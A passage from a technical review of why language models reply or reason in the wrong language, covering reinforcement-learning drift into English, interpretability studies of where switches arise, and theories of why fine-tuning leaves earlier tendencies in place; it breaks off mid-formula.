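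Some answers also contained fragments of languages that had nothing to do with the prompt, such as Japanese or Russian. These fragments were more common in fine-tuned models than in base models, so they are also hard to explain as leftovers from pretraining.

More training helped, but not in every setting. The researchers preference-tuned OLMo on 1,079 pairs in which the better response matched the main language of a mixed Korean–English prompt. Its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on English sentences with Korean nouns, and from 32.5% to 49.1% on English sentences with Chinese nouns, which the pairs didn't include. In the harder half of the test, also absent from the pairs, the pass rate rose from 77.8% to 84.0% in one setting and fell from 47.9% to 43.8% in the other.

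### Rewarding only the final answer

Training can cause reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, to use the wrong language even on the kind of question they were trained on. The failure therefore doesn't require unfamiliar inputs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the right format, but not on language. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning.

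The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question, 16 in this case. It compares each answer's reward r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To counter the mixing, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward when it trained the successor model, R1:

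language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning)

A hypothetical group of four answers to a maths question in Ukrainian shows the effect. The example omits the format reward because it would be the same for all four.

| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage | With language reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning, correct | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.58 |
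| English reasoning, correct | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Ukrainian reasoning, correct | 1 | 0.58 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Ukrainian reasoning, wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | −0.58 |

With the correctness reward alone, the English answers have a total advantage of 1.15 and the Ukrainian answers −1.15. This makes the model more likely to reason in English only because its English reasoning is more often correct. Adding the language reward reverses this, but it also gives a wrong answer in Ukrainian the same reward as a correct answer in English, which is one way it could reduce accuracy.

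DeepSeek reports that the consistency reward slightly degraded performance, but it kept the reward because people find the resulting reasoning easier to read. It also removed mixed-language reasoning from the data for a later round of supervised fine-tuning. R1 sometimes still reasoned and replied in English when a question was in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek suspects this is because the base model's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages.

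### Drifting into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measured language drift in three small models trained with GRPO on school maths problems translated into five languages. Before this training, 82.9% of the words in Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning on Ukrainian problems were Ukrainian. Afterwards, the share was 0.3%, and accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the switch happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply.

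OLMo 2 1B, whose pretraining was mostly in English, switched almost completely away from all five languages. Qwen 2.5 1.5B kept to Ukrainian, but its use of Thai fell from 87.2% to 8.3%. Llama showed nearly the opposite pattern. Adding harder problems to the training also increased switching. Qwen's reasoning on Korean school problems was 94.0% Korean after training on similar problems, but 14.5% when the training also included harder ones.

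In this case, the models reasoned mostly in the requested language until reinforcement learning pushed them towards English. Pretraining had probably made their English reasoning more accurate, and the reward then favoured it. Of the cases in this section, this one looks most like a return to the dominant pretraining language, but the shift came from new training rather than from earlier fine-tuning simply wearing off.

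Training with a reward for language consistency kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but improved accuracy by less. When the researchers instead restricted sampling during training to the likeliest tokens, 81.9% of the words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy reached 64.2%, a gain of about ten points, compared with 17 when the model switched to English. This tradeoff may be avoidable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an earlier small-scale experiment in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

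### Is mixed-language reasoning a fault?

Some researchers regard the mixing as useful. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese–English models on 500 maths problems. On the Chinese versions, the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its answers, the instruction-tuned version in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, in 77.4%. On the English versions, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers, so nearly all its switching was from Chinese into English.

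Li and colleagues tracked language mixing in a smaller model during reinforcement learning. Mixing became more common as training went on, and within each group of answers, the mixed ones did better than those in a single language. This is the same mechanism as in the invented example above. In their results for DeepSeek's models, however, R1 mixed languages in 27.1% of answers and R1-Zero in 10.9%, even though R1 was trained with the consistency reward. They suggest that this discrepancy with DeepSeek's account may come from always choosing the most likely token when generating answers.

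To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Part of the drop may have come from losing technical terms such as "undefined", which the model would normally write in English. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam, the same block improved accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on such questions but switches to English anyway, out of a habit that helps elsewhere. This suggests that the model doesn't reliably judge when switching will help.

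In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analysed about 80,000 responses in seven languages, from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned variants, to see which kinds of language mixing go with correct answers. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the reasoning was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the language of the prompt. Mixed responses did better when they used words with the right meaning and worse when they switched languages very often. These are associations, so they don't prove that switching to English would make a given answer correct.

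Their wider survey of 17 models shows that models also drift into languages other than English. Prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese. Chinese is a major pretraining language for some models, so this could still be a return to a dominant language, but the pooled results don't establish that.

Lin and Jurgens also found that fine-tuning models on translation into English, with no examples of reasoning, made them more likely to reason in English. The same training raised their accuracy by 2.3 points on average across Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, which is an improvement for someone who needs only a correct final answer in one of those languages.

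Reasoning in a language other than the user's may make it harder for people to check a model's reasoning for mistakes. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model reasons in whatever way works best, then briefly explains its answer in the user's language. The reader would then have to trust that the explanation matches the reasoning.

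## What happens inside the model when the language switches?

A language model tends to switch to the wrong language when several next words are plausible, and the choice of language usually becomes visible only in its last few layers. Researchers can prevent many of these switches by changing a small part of the network. But most of their studies include only fine-tuned models, so the results can't show whether the tendency to switch began in pretraining.

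### Where the first wrong word appears

Marchisio and colleagues looked closely at the 15 Chinese responses from Command R in which they had found nine switches into English. At each of the 1,500 tokens, they measured how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), where the sum runs over the candidate tokens i.

Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. It averaged 1.228 at the nine confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere. Responses with and without English had almost the same average entropy (0.353 and 0.365), so the model's predictions weren't more uncertain overall in the responses that switched.

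The software used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen limit, here 0.75. This set contained 3.56 tokens on average at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one response, the software happened to draw the English word "called", which was the third most likely token and had a probability of 0.221 within the set.

Nine switches in five responses is a small sample, and the result is partly inevitable. If the only candidate token is Chinese, the software has to pick it, so a chance switch to English can happen only where there are more candidates. A fairer test would compare the confusion points with other positions of equally high entropy where Command R stayed in Chinese. The entropy figures also don't explain why English words were among the candidates.

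Random sampling explains many of Command R's stray words, but not all. Across six languages, 86.5% of its responses passed the word check at a temperature of 1, and 97.2% passed when the software always chose the most likely token. In the remaining failures, the model must have ranked a wrong-language token highest at some point. Even then, a good alternative is usually available, since the Qwen researchers who built the Language Confusion Gate found that a token in the right language is nearly always among the top three.

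Llama 3 often answers entirely in English, which seems less likely to be chance. Nie and colleagues tested how much depends on the first wrong token. In the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, 36.5% of responses had every line in the right language. A version with further multilingual fine-tuning reached 96.8%. In each response that the first model got wrong, they replaced the first wrong token with the one the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. This raised the first model's share of correct responses to 68.9%, so changing one token fixed about half of the failures. The share rose from 28.0% to 78.6% for Russian, but only from 23.0% to 45.0% for Korean.

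### Reading the layers

Each layer of a model adds something to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and after the last layer a matrix U turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix early. If h is the residual stream after some middle layer, then

z = U h

gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. In a French sentence whose next word is "grand", the reading partway through might be "big". Middle layers don't always store information in the format that U expects, so the tuned lens first applies a small correction, which researchers train separately for each layer to bring its reading closer to the final output.

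Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens on Llama 3 8B's responses in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. At the position just before the confusion point, they counted how many of the ten most likely tokens at each layer were English. English dominated the early and middle layers. The target language overtook it in the last few layers when the response was correct, but English stayed ahead or even gained when the response failed.

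English dominated the middle layers of the correct responses too, so its presence there can't be enough to cause a switch. The failures differed in the final layers, where the shift from English to the requested language didn't happen.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 32B. English was more likely until about layer 55 of 64, after which the language of the prompt became more likely. They also gave the model the same prompts in English and five other languages, averaged the activations over each prompt and measured the cosine similarity between languages. Between layers 6 and 55, the similarity was about 0.99 for English and Spanish and just under 0.9 for English and Hindi. The middle layers therefore represent a question in much the same way whatever its language.

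BLOOM 7.1B, an open multilingual model, had no such bias towards English. Its middle layers were equally similar across languages, but the logit lens gave English a probability below 0.1 when the prompt was in another language. Even so, BLOOM often used the wrong language. On questions from the MMLU exam, 68.0% of its responses were in the language of the question when the whole prompt was in that language, and 29.5% when the instructions were in English. Some of those English answers may be defensible, given the English instructions, but a model can evidently respond in the wrong language even when English doesn't dominate its middle layers.

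The readings call for some caution because the lens must express every activation as tokens, even if the activation represents an idea that isn't specific to any language. If the closest match for that idea is an English word, the reading will be English.

### Is English an internal default?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the activations into features, the components introduced earlier with sparse autoencoders, and followed how each feature affected later ones. The model did much of the computation with the same features in all three languages, including ones for "small" and for the idea of an opposite. Separate features tracked the language of the text and helped select "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

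They then changed the parts one at a time. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model produce a synonym in the right language in all three cases. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the output's language but kept its meaning. Some of these edits needed unnaturally large values, about six times the normal activation for the synonym swap, so the features probably capture only part of the process.

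The language-detecting features were in the first few layers. Words in the target language appear in the later layers, but the signal that selects them can come from much earlier layers, so the output language is not necessarily determined late. The signal can also come from much earlier in the text. In Claude Opus 4.6, activations indicated Russian well before the reply began.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages, which depended more on extra features for producing a word in that language. If the signals from those extra features were too weak, the model would probably answer in English. This is a plausible explanation for why a model would fall back to English, but the evidence comes from completing very short sentences.

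Reasoning models show a related preference at the level of scripts. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to find that the mix of scripts inside the models closely matched the mix in their written reasoning, with a consistent lean towards Latin letters. Some match is unavoidable, because the activations produce the text, which then feeds back into the activations. A more informative result is that restricting the reasoning to Latin letters raised accuracy on Hindi logic puzzles by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. At least on these puzzles, the models reasoned best in the script they preferred.

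A model can also represent a question as close to English and still answer in another language. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how ten models represent questions that mix English with one of nine other languages. For each mixed question, they compared its activations with those for an all-English version and an all-Korean (or Hindi, and so on) version:

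anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

Questions with English grammar and foreign nouns had an average bias of +0.246, while those with foreign grammar and English nouns averaged −0.320. The contrast was strongest in the last 30% of the layers. It also appeared when Spanish replaced English, so it isn't specific to English. In another test, which changed the word order, the language of the words determined which version the activations were closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer they were.

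The models answered English-framed questions better (11.3 points on a word-overlap score, against 8.7), although they did best on plain English, at 14.8. The study measured only the quality of the answers, not their language. In the *OLA* tests, which did measure language, models usually answered English sentences with Korean nouns in Korean. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a model may not answer in English even when it represents the question as nearly English.

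### Editing neurons in the last layers

If switches come from a failure in the last layers, changing those layers should prevent them. Nie and colleagues tried this with individual neurons, the small units within each layer that add a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by how active they are. They scored a neuron v by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token w:

importance(v) = log p(w with v) − log p(w without v)

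The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The method is biased toward that result because it converts each neuron's contribution directly into token probabilities. An early neuron that acts through later layers would score low even if the language switch depended on it.

They then set 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons to zero and compared three ways of choosing the 100. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages.

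| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7 |
| Those most often among the top scorers | 35.8 |
| Those with the highest total score | 67.1 |
| Those whose score fell most after multilingual fine-tuning | 77.8 |

The best method more than doubled the score, which is strong evidence that these neurons help cause the switches. The method requires a second model that already has the multilingual fine-tuning, so it is mainly useful for explaining the fault.

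In the paper's tables, multilingual fine-tuning got 98.0% of lines right on average, and editing came within five points of it in only three of the 14 languages (Chinese, Italian and Portuguese). This doesn't support the paper's claim that editing matches fine-tuning for most languages. With editing, Korean reached 40.3% and Japanese 50.0%, which means much of the fault in those languages must lie outside what was edited. The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, though it fell by nine points in Vietnamese.

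### Training only the last layers

Tamo and colleagues trained the last layers instead of switching off parts of them, fine-tuning only the last two layers of Qwen3 32B and the last layer of BLOOM. The paper describes these as 3–5% of the parameters, but by its own counts they are about 5% of Qwen3 32B and about 7% of BLOOM. They used 2,500 business questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, holding back a fifth for checking. The instructions were in English, but the worked reasoning was in the language of the question.

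For comparison, they trained all layers in one version and a random selection of layers in another. The table shows the results for Qwen3 32B on other subjects and tasks. "Language" is the percentage of responses in the language of the question, and "task" is the score for correct answers.

| Test | Measure | Before | All layers | Last two | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, English instructions | Language | 8.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
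| | Task | 60.5 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 1.7 |
| Maths problems, English instructions | Language | 6.8 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 53.8 |
| | Task | 57.0 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| Reading questions, wrong English answers included | Language | 42.0 | 76.0 | 97.6 | 37.8 |
| | Task | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 |

Training two layers worked about as well as training all of them, and much better when the prompt included wrong English answers. The abstract gives the result as over 98%, which is true of nearly every test, but the result with wrong English answers in the prompt is slightly below that.

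The experiment shows that changing the last layers is enough to correct the language, but not that the fault was there. Everything the model writes passes through those layers, so training them could compensate for a problem earlier in the model. The random selection should have ruled this out, but afterward the model could answer almost no questions, so it isn't a useful comparison. Training two middle layers without breaking the model would have been a better test.

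Tamo and colleagues also repeated their layer readings after training and found that the middle layers still represented the languages alike. Those layers were frozen, so their activations for the same prompt couldn't have changed, though the researchers present the finding as evidence that the fix stayed local.

### Features for particular languages

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for the signal behind a switch without first converting activations into words. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, used them to study unwanted Chinese in five small chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The autoencoder first computes a value for each feature s from the residual stream x:

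f(x) = W x + b

Most work on features discards negative values, but these researchers kept them because the values show how far a feature is from becoming active. To find the features for a language, they compared each feature's average activation on text in that language with its average on text in the others, and chose the features with the largest difference.

In all five models, the value of the Chinese feature rose over the few tokens before the first Chinese character. To test whether it helped cause the switch, the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream in the last layer, at the token just before the switch:

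x′ = x − λd

Here d is the feature's direction and λ sets how much of it to subtract. Larger values of λ prevented more switches. Subtracting the English feature had little effect, so the result didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

This is good causal evidence, but about a very late step. The last layer at that position is about to produce the Chinese character, so removing "Chinese" from it is close to lowering the scores of Chinese tokens directly. The rise over the preceding tokens is more interesting because it hints that something builds up before the switch. It would be useful as a warning only if such rises rarely happen without a switch.

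### Using the features in fine-tuning

Subtracting a feature at every step slows the model and can damage other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore built the correction into supervised fine-tuning by adding a second penalty to the usual one:

loss = usual penalty + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α)

The sum covers the features s of the unwanted language and is computed only on text in other languages. The threshold α is the feature's normal value for the language of the text. For example, if the Chinese feature is usually −0.5 on English text, a value of 0.3 adds 0.8 to the sum, while a value of −0.7 adds nothing. With a threshold of zero, a value of −0.1 would also add nothing, although it is unusually high for English. In most tests, zero thresholds reduced switching less than thresholds set to the normal values.

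The experiments started from base models. For each unwanted language, the researchers built a dataset of 100,000 examples in English, 100,000 in that language and 10,000 in others. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the unwanted language when they shouldn't have. The "token penalty" version lowers the probability of tokens in the unwanted language without using features.

| Model | Chinese: ordinary | Chinese: token penalty | Chinese: features | Korean: ordinary | Korean: token penalty | Korean: features |
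|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 3.45 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Across two dataset sizes and three languages (the third was Russian), the feature method cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. It also beat the token penalty in all 30, which suggests that the features contain something useful beyond a list of forbidden tokens. Reinforcement learning with a language consistency reward did better than the feature method in only two cases. Scores on general tests changed by −2.9 to +4.1 points.

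In the ordinary results, all five models produced unwanted Korean more often after training on the larger dataset than on one about half the size. Gemma 2 2B's rate was 3.45% with the larger dataset and 1.06% with the smaller one. If the Korean were left over from pretraining, more fine-tuning should have reduced it, or at least not tripled it. Nearly half of each dataset was in Korean, so the fine-tuning itself probably contributed. But unwanted Russian did not consistently increase with dataset size.

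*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes the method as one of its applications. Its Qwen3 results are the same ones Deng and colleagues reported, so they aren't a second confirmation. It adds an example in which a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese near the top and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. This single case shows how a developer might diagnose a failure, but it doesn't show how often the diagnosis would work.

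### Does the tendency date from pretraining?

Three separate claims must be true for these experiments to show that the pretraining prior is still inside the model and fine-tuning has only covered it up. The model must contain a representation of the wrong language, that representation must help cause the switch, and the tendency to activate it in the wrong place must come from pretraining.

Language features clearly exist before fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues worked with them in base models, and six of the seven models covered by *Qwen-Scope* are base models. A model that can write Chinese must have some internal way of representing Chinese, so the existence of these features doesn't show that Chinese is likely in an English answer.

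The neuron edits and feature subtractions support the second claim but can't settle the third, because they work the same way wherever the tendency came from. Two models could have the same Chinese feature, active in Thai text because of pretraining in one and faulty fine-tuning examples in the other. Subtracting the feature would prevent unwanted Chinese in both.

To date the tendency, researchers have to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A few studies do this, though they measure different things:

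| Study | Models compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Le and Li | Llama 2 7B, base and chat | Accuracy and answer quality after removing neurons |
| *Sharing Matters* | BLOOM and its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ | Neurons active in every language |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Languages in the written reasoning |
| Tamo and colleagues | BLOOM and Qwen3 32B, before and after corrective training | Layer readings and output language |
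| Nie and colleagues | Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B | Neurons that promote the wrong language |

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether something in the base model persists after fine-tuning. Le and Li looked for neurons that the base Llama 2 7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese, then removed the same neurons from the chat version. In the base model, removing the Vietnamese neurons cut accuracy on Vietnamese reading questions from 37.2% to 22.3%, about the level of guessing. But it also cut accuracy on English exam questions from 45.8% to 35.2%, so these neurons weren't only for Vietnamese. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did. The tests measure how well the model answers, so they could show that an ability survives fine-tuning, but not that a tendency to switch languages does.

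The other comparisons suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model handles languages. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that a larger share of neurons were active in every language in BLOOMZ than in BLOOM. This fits Li and Murray's finding that fine-tuning made mT5's representations of different languages more alike. Wang and colleagues measured language mixing by the entropy of the languages in each chain of reasoning, which is zero when the chain uses only one language. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs raised the entropy from 0.07 to 0.23 in the already fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, and by smaller amounts in two Qwen models. Li and colleagues also saw mixing rise during reinforcement learning.

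Llama 3 is the most instructive case because researchers have studied both its outputs and its internals. In the benchmark results described earlier, the base 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt, while the fine-tuned one often didn't. If the 8B model behaves the same way, the neurons that Nie and colleagues found may have become harmful only during Meta's fine-tuning. Both models they studied had already been through that fine-tuning, so their results can't settle this. Running the same analysis on the base 8B model would show whether those neurons promoted English before fine-tuning.

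*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, describes work that traced when multilingual factual knowledge emerged by comparing saved copies of a model from different points in pretraining. Extending this comparison through each stage of fine-tuning could show when a model first began to favour the wrong language on a given prompt.

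## Why would fine-tuning leave earlier tendencies in place?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a tendency might survive fine-tuning. The training may penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. It may change only which task the model infers from a prompt, or make small changes on top of abilities that stay intact. The model may also revert because of the large amount of pretraining data. Each explanation has some experimental support, but mostly from tasks that don't involve choosing a language. Fine-tuning on English alone can also overturn a strong multilingual habit, which is a problem for all of these explanations.

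### A penalty for moving away

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually includes a term that keeps the model near its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the standard objective, which training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage and π is the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when every response has the same probability under both models. β sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of divergence.

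The best possible model under this objective gives a response x the probability

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

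The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every response the old model could produce is still possible after fine-tuning. Training reduces the probability of each bad response in proportion to how probable it was before.

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. When we compare two responses, Z cancels:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in reward) / β

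Suppose a model's odds of starting an answer in English rather than German are 9 to 1, a log-odds of about 2.2. If German gets 0.5 more reward and β is 0.1, training shifts the log-odds by 5 towards German. Suppose also that this shift is weaker on inputs unlike the training data.

| Input | Shift towards German | Share of answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 90% |
| Like the training data | 5 | 5.7% |
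| Somewhat different | 3 | 31% |
| Very different | 1 | 77% |

The numbers are invented, and the weakening is an assumption, because the formula describes only the ideal result for each prompt that the training covers. If the shift does weaken on other prompts, the old preference comes back without any further training.

This explanation works only if the base model preferred the wrong language. If it had favoured German 9 to 1, losing the whole shift from fine-tuning would leave only 10% of answers in English. Llama 3's wrong-language answers are not a relapse of this kind. Judging by the 70B model's average failure rates in the six-language comparison, fine-tuning shifted the log-odds by about 4.9 towards the wrong language, almost as far as the hypothetical training above shifts them towards the right one.

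### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

Developers train many recent reasoning models without this penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that, in theory, the best model under reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Real training stops well before that, and there is evidence that the trained model stays fairly close to the starting model even without the penalty.

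Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. Both methods improved the new skill. Scores on unrelated older tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers argue that this is because reinforcement learning samples from the model's own responses, so it mostly reweights things the model already does, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards any text the developers choose.

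The researchers then looked for something that predicts forgetting under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used supervised labels that were correct but as close as possible to what the small network already did, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the algorithm seems to matter less than how far training moves the model from its starting point.

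A language habit often doesn't survive training in which the reward doesn't depend on language, although this explanation predicts that it should. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) started from one multilingual fine-tuned model and trained it in two ways. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.5% with a reward for correct answers alone and 60.1% with a procedure that also rewarded the target language. But the model kept to the target language only 8.7% of the time after the first kind of training, compared with 99.8% after the second.

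The formula with the penalty would not produce so complete a switch. Suppose a model attempts a problem in Ukrainian 80% of the time and gets half of those attempts right. It attempts the problem in English the other 20% of the time and always gets it right. Correct answers earn the same reward in either language, so under the formula their relative probabilities don't change. However large the reward, the English share can't exceed 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. Yet in the Ukrainian experiment described earlier, Ukrainian fell to 0.3% of the words. This is probably because the model chooses a language in its first few words, before it has worked anything out. Rewarding correct English answers therefore makes the model more likely to start in English on every problem, including those it could have solved in Ukrainian.

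The new tendency can also spread beyond the training task. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested its Korean maths models on general-knowledge questions in Korean. The share of Korean words in the output was 71.6% after training on school maths alone, but 23.4% after training that included harder problems. In this case, the unfamiliar inputs brought out the newest tendency rather than the oldest.

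In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) deliberately overrode models' tendency to reason in the prompt's language. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters without a KL penalty, and gave correct answers a bonus if the reasoning was in English. After 500 training steps on prompts in a single language, the models reasoned in English in 90.7% of their answers to prompts in that language. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma 3 1B, which kept reasoning in the prompt's language after training in some languages.

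### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from its prompt. On this view, called the task inference hypothesis, a model that seems to have lost an ability may still have it but no longer apply it to a given prompt.

The idea is easier to state with a formula. If θ stands for the possible tasks, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

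P(y | x) = Σ P(y | θ, x) × P(θ | x), where the sum runs over the tasks θ.

A model's response depends on how likely the model is to infer a particular task from the prompt and on how it carries out that task. Suppose a Korean question leads a model to infer "answer in Korean" with probability 0.95. English-only fine-tuning could lower this to 0.05 without making the model's Korean any worse.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether forgetting comes from the second factor. They fine-tuned four chat models on one task after another and tracked each task's function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task inside the model. To compute it, they gave the model prompts containing worked examples, found the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens)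 that most influenced the answers, and added up those heads' average activations.

When performance on an old task fell, its function vector had usually changed, and when the vector moved back, performance often recovered. In one comparison, adding the original vector for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, raised scores by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newest training task raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The model could evidently still do much of the old task. These gains are somewhat inflated, since the paper tried five layers for each intervention and reported the best.

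Another of the paper's results fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the model has only become unsure which task it faces. If that were so, worked examples in the prompt should help. But after Llama 2 7B Chat had trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples, which is about what guessing would give. Jiang and colleagues think fine-tuning had distorted how the model infers a task from examples. The same may have happened to the fine-tuned LLaMA translation model, which five examples also failed to help.

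For language, the hypothesis predicts that small changes to a prompt can restore the right language, and that failures will be common where the prompt is ambiguous. The *OLA* results fit, since stating the reply language in a mixed prompt nearly eliminated the errors. The hypothesis also predicts that making a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating it, could bring back earlier behaviour. But it doesn't predict that pretraining will override fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can teach a model to infer "answer in English" from a Korean question just as well as it can teach the opposite.

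### Thin changes

A related explanation is that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact and adds something small on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this addition a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*.

Their main experiment used a small model that had learned to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned it to count the letter b instead of a. In some versions of the data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and impaired its ability to count b. A simple classifier could also recover the count of a from the model's activations.

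The result depends a lot on the set-up. The model could fit the data using a shortcut that reused the old ability, and it learned to do so. In a related test with a hand-built model, the internal computation did change when the learning rate was ten times higher and the shortcut was absent. The result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make only superficial changes when those are enough to fit the data. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities is broader than this evidence supports.

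Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After the most effective method, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the gap could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

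In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about facts, arguing that a drop in performance after new training often doesn't mean the model has lost the knowledge.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, asked what determines whether knowledge is hidden or lost. They trained a transformer on made-up biographies and then on facts about new people. With one choice of new facts, the model stopped recalling a set of old facts, recovered many of them while still training only on new ones, and then slowly lost them again.

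They explain this with a much smaller network, in which each fact links a subject to an answer. The subjects' representations have a common part of strength α. When the network learns new facts, the internal state h of every old fact moves at the rate

dh/dt = −α × δ

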